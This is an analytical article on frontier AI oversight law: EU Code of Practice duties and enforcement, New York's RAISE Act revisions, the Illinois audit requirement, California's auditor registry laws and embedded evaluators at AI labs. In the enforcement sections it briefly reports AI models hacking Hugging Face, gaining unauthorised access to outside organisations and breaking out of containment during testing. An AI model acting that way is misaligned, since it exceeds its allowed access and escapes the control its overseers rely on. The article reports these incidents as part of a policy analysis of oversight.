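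The company must also argue in the same report that the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which its argument would fail, and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. If new evidence, such as a serious incident or a near miss, undermines the argument, the company must update the report. It must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the company is about to release a better one.

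The public gets far less information than the authorities do. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards. A company could argue that no summary is necessary. Article 55 does not require publication, and it places the information that authorities obtain under the Act's confidentiality rules. A European may therefore learn more about a company's safety plan from the version that SB 53 requires it to publish.

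### Outside evaluators

The Code calls for the full assessment before release to include qualified independent external evaluators as well as the company's own testers. In the example, an outside team would also test the model's ability to attack networks. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The company must give them enough access, information and time. It must also attach their reports, if available, to the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows.

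Samwald and colleagues allow a company to go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first case is a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed an assessment or was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor gains that add no material risk), and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The second is when the company cannot find anyone qualified. It must have searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must take the missing evidence into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company must justify either exception in the Model Report.

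Outside testing continues after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards and to any written reasoning the models produce. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it usually can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These rules partly address the California Report's concern about researchers losing their accounts, but they protect only the evaluators the company selects.

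The company also decides at first whether an evaluator is qualified. The AI Office has started to develop its own standards. In July 2026 it held a workshop where it presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence, and experts from 19 organisations commented on it, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Call for participants* announces another workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. One question for that workshop is when a company may redact or delay these evaluators' reports.

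All of these people evaluate models. The Code doesn't require an outside audit of whether a company followed its Framework, so the company can do its yearly check of its own conduct entirely in-house.

### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but Article 55 binds them either way. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other methods.

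A company that signs the Code can still be penalised, since the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. By contrast, a company that complies with a European harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. A company that follows neither the Code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter has little practical effect on many of the other signatories, because it applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

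Meta has not signed the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach.

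Meta's complaint has some basis. For example, the Code requires outside evaluators, with narrow exceptions, but the four duties in Article 55 do not mention them. The Commission replied in its report on the July workshop that involving external evaluators is a key element of the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If the Commission applies that view to companies outside the Code, a provider that refused to sign might still have to hire outside evaluators or explain why its own tests are just as reliable. Refusing to sign would then save it little work, and it would have to design its own method and persuade the regulator that it was adequate.

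### The AI Office's powers

The duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 it has had formal powers, which the European Commission lists in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also ask a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

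The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas SB 53 caps each violation at $1 million regardless of company size. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for ignoring a formal request or refusing access to a model.

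The Commission has adopted a regulation that sets out procedures for using these powers. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026 and is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It covers how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate it. A company facing a possible fine can see the Commission's file and reply in writing to its preliminary findings.

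The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left this timetable in place. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category defined by what a system is used for, to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the amended text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, providers of systemic-risk models still have the same choice between a code, a standard and alternative means. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* notes that the AI Office can enforce the rules on existing models only from 2027.

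### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start by discussing a company's practices with it, in what the Office calls technical compliance dialogues. It planned to intensify these talks after 2 August and to use its formal powers where the talks were not enough.

The Commission's AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators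 and how they monitored a model's use after release. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and may fine the company for ignoring that one.

After OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers on 11 September to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

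The Commission has so far used a milder tool, formal requests for information. The AI Office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing a Euronews report. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the requests on 25 November. The AI Office asked about every instance in which a model broke out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. Some of the questions came from the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

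By early December the Commission had announced no fine and no order to restrict a model. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, particularly when it starts by collecting evidence. But the Commission also has few resources, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism within Europe of both the pace and the resourcing of enforcement. Getting access to models has also been slow, and the delay for Anthropic's most powerful model ended only in September (Euronews, 2026, in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*).

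### Models that escape during testing

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption puts the companies' tests beyond the AI Office's reach. If they are right, a company could run a dangerous unreleased model for months without any duty under Article 55.

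There are two good arguments against that reading. First, Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and those words would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Second, the exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions. A company that sets up a closed test hasn't chosen real-world conditions, but it is hard to call the test a laboratory exercise once the model is breaking into another organisation's computers.

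OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which calls for managing risks throughout development, including before release. This makes it awkward for them to argue that the Act has nothing to do with their tests. But their signatures don't settle the legal question, because a voluntary code cannot widen the law. The European Commission's interpretation can't settle it either. Its *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

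### Judging whether a plan is adequate

The AI Office can ask whether a provider's safety plan was good enough, whereas a weak plan is not in itself a violation of SB 53. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks regardless of what they promise in their plans, and signatories of the Code have committed to a state-of-the-art Framework and to criteria they can justify.

If the company in the example had defined tier 3 as breaking into every government network in Europe within an hour, its model would stay in tier 2 for years. The company could release a capable hacking tool while following its plan, and so keep its promise under SB 53. In Europe, the AI Office could reject the definition, test the model itself and require stronger safeguards before the company continued to sell the model.

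The usefulness of that power depends on the AI Office's ability to make such judgements, and it has not yet publicly made one. The Code relies on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", and companies can only guess how strictly the AI Office will apply them until it or a court decides a case. This supports Meta's point about legal uncertainty.

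## Annual audits dropped in New York and required in Illinois

California's law does not require anyone outside a company to check whether it follows its own safety plan. New York legislators proposed requiring a yearly outside audit in 2025 but dropped the requirement before they voted. Illinois enacted one in July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

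### How New York lost its audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a much stricter bill than the current law. As introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, reported any noncompliance and assessed the company's internal controls. The developer would have published a redacted version of the report and given the attorney general the full version on request.

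The first version also capped fines at 5% of the total compute cost of training a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15% for later ones. A company that had spent $1 billion on that compute could have been fined up to $50 million for a first violation. A revised version, published by the New York State Senate, replaced the percentages with maximums of $10 million and $30 million but kept the audit.

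The next version of the bill had no audit requirement. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* dates the two texts to 3 June and 10 June 2025, and the legislature passed the second on 12 June. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), there were concerns about the audit's cost to developers and its effectiveness. Legislators also cut a section protecting employees who report risks. Assemblymember Alex Bores said his office believed New York's labour law already covered most of that conduct. Days later, the California Report supported independent assessment.

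The weakened bill passed the Assembly 119–22 and the Senate 58–1, based on the party totals in Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025).

The text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December was the version of 10 June, which did not include the audit. Two law firms have since mistakenly described the audit as part of the law she signed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists it among the act's requirements, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) counts its removal among the changes made in 2026.

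### What Hochul signed and what replaced it

When Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, it still required large developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before releasing a frontier model, and barred them from releasing one that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. Developers also had to keep records of their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

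Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". New York governors can negotiate changes, called "chapter amendments", in return for a signature, and the legislature then passes them as a separate bill. MultiState reports that Hochul has done this with roughly one bill in seven. She signed the amendments to this bill on 27 March 2026.

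The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original provisions and replaced them with text modelled on SB 53.

| | Version of 3 June 2025 | Signed in December 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
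| State's right to see the full safety plan | On request, apart from what federal law protects | On request, apart from what federal law protects | None stated |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million |

Hochul had a point about specificity, since a company could not know in advance which risks a court would call unreasonable. But the amendments removed the standard instead of defining it more precisely, and gave companies a list of topics to write about. They also dropped a rule that had covered some smaller models made by distilling a frontier model, so New York no longer addresses distillation as a way around the compute threshold.

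New York's new text is slightly firmer than California's in one respect. Both states' safety frameworks cover the same ten topics, but California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company that publishes only general statements would have a harder time defending them in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two frameworks identical despite this difference in wording.

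New York has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and the large developers pay for the office. It can make rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, and could require companies to send it their frameworks. Cooley points out that California's law gives its agency no similar power. A rule requiring developers to hire auditors would probably go beyond reporting and publication, so restoring the audit requirement may take new legislation.

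The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large frontier developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. Spangler (2026) reported in September that the state's AI oversight office was getting its first full-time employee (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". By mid-November the office had opened registration, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

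### Illinois adopts the audit

Illinois used the same Californian template but added a yearly audit much like the one New York had dropped. *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) reports that the state Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5. The House also approved the bill, with final adoption on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

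The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large frontier developers must register with the state's emergency management agency. A year later, they must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The framework's later start makes little difference to companies that California already requires to have one, except that Illinois can't penalise them for breaking it until 2028.

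The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so if a company hires an auditor late in 2028, the first public report might not appear until 2029.

#### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks compliance with a single section of the act. That section contains most of the duties Illinois copied from SB 53, including those on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Because the company must comply with its framework, the audit covers every promise in it.

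The required audit covers the commitments in a company's framework about responding to incidents. It doesn't cover the duties to report incidents and to protect employees who raise concerns, because those are in other sections. An auditor might therefore have to report that a company ignored its own emergency procedure, but not that it told the state about the emergency too late.

#### Access and independence

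The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The act does not specifically mention staff interviews or access to the models. An auditor could argue that test logs and a working copy of a model are necessary materials, but if the company disagrees, the act provides no procedure for settling the dispute.

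Companies can also require an auditor to work on their premises, forbid it to copy or remove documents, and restrict note-taking. These precautions make leaks less likely but the auditor's job harder. An auditor comparing hundreds of test records with a framework needs notes, and may later need them to defend a finding that the company disputes.

Under the act, an auditor is independent only if it and the company have no financial interest in each other. The company can pay the auditor but can't make any payment depend on the result. The company chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The act does not define "financial interest" or expressly forbid an auditor from selling the company other services.

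Employees may be an important source of information for auditors. SB 53 protects only staff who work on incident risk, whereas Illinois has also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. That protection is not limited to reports made to particular people, so it seems to cover a programmer who tells the auditor about a skipped test.

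#### The report and who can read it

The auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, the report must describe and explain them and recommend ways to improve compliance. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority to do their job. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, the auditor's staff and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

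The company receives the report first. Within 30 days, it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact the report on the same grounds that SB 53 allows. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

Illinois officials have no stated right to the unredacted report. If they ask for the report, the company must give them access "with redactions". New York's first draft would have let the attorney general demand the unredacted version. Illinois exempts any unredacted report the state holds from its public records law, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain one sometimes. If a company refused to provide one, the Illinois Attorney General would probably have to seek it through an investigation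 or a lawsuit.

A developer that fails to have an audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The act sets no penalty for an auditor that does careless work.

### A weak test can pass the audit

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each model before release with 100 written questions about handling dangerous viruses, and to hold the model back if it answers more than 80 correctly. The model gets 62 right and the company releases it. But the questions cover only textbook facts, and the model is very good at working out why a laboratory procedure has failed and how to fix it, which the questions don't measure. A novice trying to grow a virus might need that kind of help.

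The auditor reads the framework and finds the test log, which shows that the company tested the right model before the release and that the score was below the limit. Because the company did what it promised, the auditor can report that it substantially complied. The act does not require the auditor to report that the test was too weak. The auditor must recommend improvements only if it finds a material deviation, and even those recommendations concern how the company ensures compliance.

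The same audit would catch several other failures, provided that the auditor saw the relevant records.

| What the company did | What the auditor would have to report |
|---|---|
| Ran the test a week after release | A broken promise |
| Got a score of 85 and released the model anyway | A broken promise |
| Tested one version, then trained the model further and released it untested | Probably a broken promise, depending on the wording |
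| Left the test result out of its transparency report | A violation of the act's publication rules |
| Ran the weak test on time and got a score of 62 | No violation |

The weak test could still become a compliance problem if the company had overstated what it could show. If the framework promised a test good enough to rule out serious help with biological weapons, the auditor would have to consider whether the questions could do that. The company might also have told the public that the model could not help a novice, even though its own biologists had warned that the questions were too easy. The audit covers materially misleading statements, and this could be one, because the exemption for statements made in good faith applies only if they were also reasonable.

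An auditor could also mention the problem, since the act sets only the minimum contents of the report. But the company could hire a less forthcoming auditor the next year. An outside evaluator who tested the model directly would be more likely to notice what the written questions missed. Illinois, like California, does not require a company to hire such an evaluator.

The audit New York dropped was also a compliance audit, but it would have addressed this problem. The drafts that included it required developers to have appropriate safeguards and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An auditor checking compliance with those duties would have had to look beyond the virus test's date and score and judge whether the safeguards were appropriate for what the model could do, and therefore whether the test was any good.

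Hochul's objection about specificity would have applied even more strongly to that kind of audit. Two auditors might have disagreed about whether a risk was unreasonable, with no definition to settle the question. Auditors can make the judgement required in Illinois more consistently, but the company decides how strict its tests should be.

The early New York drafts also required a safety plan to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. Such a rule would help auditors in Illinois, but the state copied California's looser wording. If a framework promises only "suitable testing for biological risks", an auditor could find almost any test compliant. The audit therefore gives a company another reason to avoid precise promises.

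### Arguments for and against the audit

Without an audit, companies assess their own compliance. When Pritzker signed the bill, he said that without guardrails, "a handful of actors" would escape accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people, the Daily Herald reported. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, called it a bipartisan effort to put safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

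The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows what an audit could add. The Midas Project relied on published documents, whereas an auditor could have read the test records and seen when OpenAI settled on its interpretation of the framework. The auditor would also have had to sign a statement about whether OpenAI had complied. The auditor might have accepted OpenAI's interpretation, but readers would have had the opinion of someone who had seen the evidence.

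Audits may also change how a company behaves before an auditor arrives. An employee who wants to postpone a promised test has to consider that an outsider may later compare the test date with the model's release date. Even a narrow audit is useful for this purpose, because pressure to release a model can lead a company to skip tests or add safeguards late.

The technology industry publicly attacked the New York bill mainly for its burden on business. Mowshowitz reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against it before the vote. Brianna January of the industry group Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz replied that none of those start-ups would have had to do anything, because the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute.

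That reply also answers much of the complaint about cost in Illinois, where every audited company has more than $500 million in revenue. A $2 million audit would cost the smallest of them 0.4% of its revenue. The penalties are a more awkward problem, because at that price a company could skip its first audit and pay the maximum penalty for half as much. It would also risk a public lawsuit and higher penalties later, which would probably deter most large firms.

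A more serious objection is that audits could expose secrets. An auditor may see unreleased test results and descriptions of a company's defences, which would be valuable to rivals and attackers. To limit this risk, the act lets companies control how the auditor works and redact what the public reads. A company that uses both powers strictly could leave readers with little more than the auditor's statement that it substantially complied.

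The act's requirements for auditors are also loose. A firm needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet that part of the test by hiring a few specialists. Specialists who understand these models well enough are scarce, and the companies that need auditing compete to hire them.

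The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where accountants have long-established rules on how much evidence they need before they sign. The act names no equivalent for frontier AI and does not define substantial compliance. One auditor might examine every test that a company promised while another examined only ten, and both could report that the company had substantially complied.

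## Who may audit an AI developer

Illinois will require companies to hire auditors before anyone has settled what makes an auditor competent. California set rules for auditors first, in two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, but SB 53 still does not require developers to hire one. Newsom said recent incidents had reinforced the case for safeguards, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*.

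Senator Jerry McNerney, who authored SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework. Under the bill, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs), expert bodies that assess the risks of AI systems and models. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from selling certain audits.

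| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Assessors that want the state's designation | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law |
| What is compulsory | Nothing, for assessors or developers, unless an assessor seeks designation | Registration and rules of conduct for auditors; no developer has to hire one |
| What the agency still has to produce | Application rules, criteria for designation, procedures for suspending an IVO | The registry, its fees and a way to report misconduct |
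| When | By 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029, when the ban on unregistered auditors also begins |

### Voluntary designation under SB 813

SB 813 was originally far more generous to AI companies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) analysed a version that would have given them civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model or application if a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified it. That immunity would have made a lenient certifier extremely valuable to its clients. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a different version, which would have created a state commission with two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a more advanced one for safety.

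Legislators dropped the immunity, the commission and the two sets of standards. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer might still pay for an audit because it could show the result to a jury. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make anyone liable under the law.

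An organisation applying to become an IVO will have to submit its qualifications and its proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and justify how it measures them, and whether it has enough technical staff. These requirements go beyond what Illinois requires of an auditor. An IVO assessing biological risk would have reason to object to the virus test described earlier, because it measured the wrong skills.

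The agency must also consider the applicant's independence. The company being assessed may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The IVO must be independent of the company in its operations and management, and free to reach its own conclusions. The agency must write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, and these must take account of conflicts of interest, misstatements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses, among other failures.

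The agency still has to identify standards, with help from working groups whose members must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the systems best, but their employers may later pay for assessments under standards the engineers helped choose. The agency must report the groups' findings to the Legislature.

Each IVO will send the agency and the Legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report covers the IVO's methods and any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. It does not have to include findings about any company. The law also does not give an IVO a right to see a developer's records or models, so its access depends on what the developer agrees to.

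### The registry under AB 1405

From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would have to register, but a laboratory that only tests whether a model can write malware probably would not. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes the rule too broadly, as a ban on any unregistered AI audit.

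It is less clear whether a firm carrying out the Illinois audit would need to register in California. AB 1405's definition refers to "state law", but the bill has auditors list the California laws under which they work. It also doesn't affect audits required by other statutes that become operative before its own effective dates, and the Illinois duty starts a year before the ban. Since the two states' frameworks have almost the same scope, a cautious firm would register anyway.

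According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by supplying its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditor. Registration does not require an examination, so clients can use the registry to compare firms but cannot assume that the state has tested their competence.

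The act does impose duties on those who register. An auditor must follow widely recognized industry standards where appropriate ones exist, and assign people who together have the skills for the job. Its report must contain:

- the scope, the results and the evidence behind them;
- remedies for each deficiency, where appropriate;
- a description of whether the company followed its internal safety standards, so far as the audit covers them;
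- anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in access or evidence.

The last item should make it harder for a company to restrict an auditor and then present the report as a full examination. But the auditor gives the report only to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for ten years, which would help an investigator who already knew what to look for.

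AB 1405 is stricter than Illinois on some conflicts of interest. A registered auditor cannot audit a system or control that it designed or ran for the client, and cannot accept an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also cannot assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit, but the enacted version bans job talks only during the audit.

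The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence standards if they follow their profession's rules, including the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct. They also meet its standards for reports if they satisfy one more condition. The state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Accountants therefore don't have to follow two overlapping sets of rules, but two firms auditing the same developer could be held to different standards.

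Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and auditors may not punish employees who do. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, but the act specifies no fine.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Virginia may follow, since its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study and recommend a system for licensing independent AI auditors. Lawmakers could consider the recommended system in early 2027.

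### State-assigned evaluators in the ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would require the outside scrutiny that California's two laws leave voluntary. The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, or AB 1, would amend SB 53. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, according to Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), and the companies would not choose them.

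The bill would cover more developers than SB 53 does. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill lowers the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which is also the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The 200-billion-parameter model in the table of thresholds, trained with 2.4×10^25 operations, would therefore come under the Californian rules for the first time.

The new bill would define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 requires more than $500 million in revenue. A young laboratory that had raised $2 billion from investors, spent $800 million of it on research and sold almost nothing would therefore escape the strictest duties of SB 53 but not those of the new bill.

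The bill would require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. Mowshowitz notes that it counts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. The bill would also extend and speed up incident reporting. An evaluator inside the company could see whether the risk assessment took place before staff began using a model, which no outsider can check from a system card.

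Under the bill, the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). This is the bill's strongest power. SB 53 relies on the developer's own promise to halt, whereas an emergency order would let the state act while the danger was still developing. Officials would need prompt and accurate information from inside the company to use this power well, and embedded evaluators could provide some of it.

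SB 27, a companion bill by State Senator Josh Becker, would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing resources between reducing risks, research and serving customers. An independent party would have to verify the figures. The bill would also let the state limit how much computing power a company devotes to frontier research.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors both bills with the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project. Mowshowitz endorses AB 1, expecting its technical problems to be fixed, and calls SB 27 much more aggressive. White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the new legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. Legislators could still change or reject either bill before it reaches the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra. According to Newsweek, a draft federal bill could conflict with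 some of the Californian requirements if Congress passed it as written.

### Outsiders at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have already given outside evaluators access without being legally required to. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

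OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Who chooses the outsider | Who controls access | Who controls redaction | Who publishes |
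|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | The company | The company, which must supply all materials reasonably necessary | The company, on grounds set by law | The company |
| Audit under AB 1405 | The client | The client, by contract | No rule, since publication is optional | Nobody has to |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement | Anthropic | Anthropic, narrowly | METR |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement | OpenAI and the assessor, through the agreed scope | OpenAI, for confidential information | The assessors, after any agreed delay |

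The voluntary arrangements go further than the Illinois law on publication. METR can write its own account of what it found at Anthropic, whereas an Illinois auditor has to rely on the company to publish the audit report. The outsiders at both companies also stay longer than a yearly audit would usually take, so they are more likely to notice decisions as staff make them.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside large banks. METR's staff have similar daily access, but a bank does not choose its examiners, and its regulator can order changes. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. The ASSURE Act comes closer to bank supervision because the state would assign the evaluators, and another state body could act on a serious danger.

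A voluntary arrangement can acquire some legal force. If Anthropic promised METR continuous access in its SB 53 framework, the promise would bind the company until it changed the framework. Anthropic would be freer to drop the arrangement if it had announced it only in a blog post.

METR's presence at both companies also shows how few organisations can do this work. The shortage gives a respected evaluator some bargaining power, since a company could not easily replace it. But it also makes it hard to carry out a rule that auditors must rotate or that the state must assign them at random. The EU's Code of Practice allows for a similar shortage of external evaluators.

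### When the audited company picks and pays

Illinois, SB 813 and AB 1405 all let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. Illinois and SB 813 ban payments that depend on the audit's result, but the auditor still has a larger incentive to please the company, which is the prospect of future fees. For example, an auditor that earns $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the job for another four years could lose $8 million by writing a harsh report this year, even if no contract ties its pay to the result.

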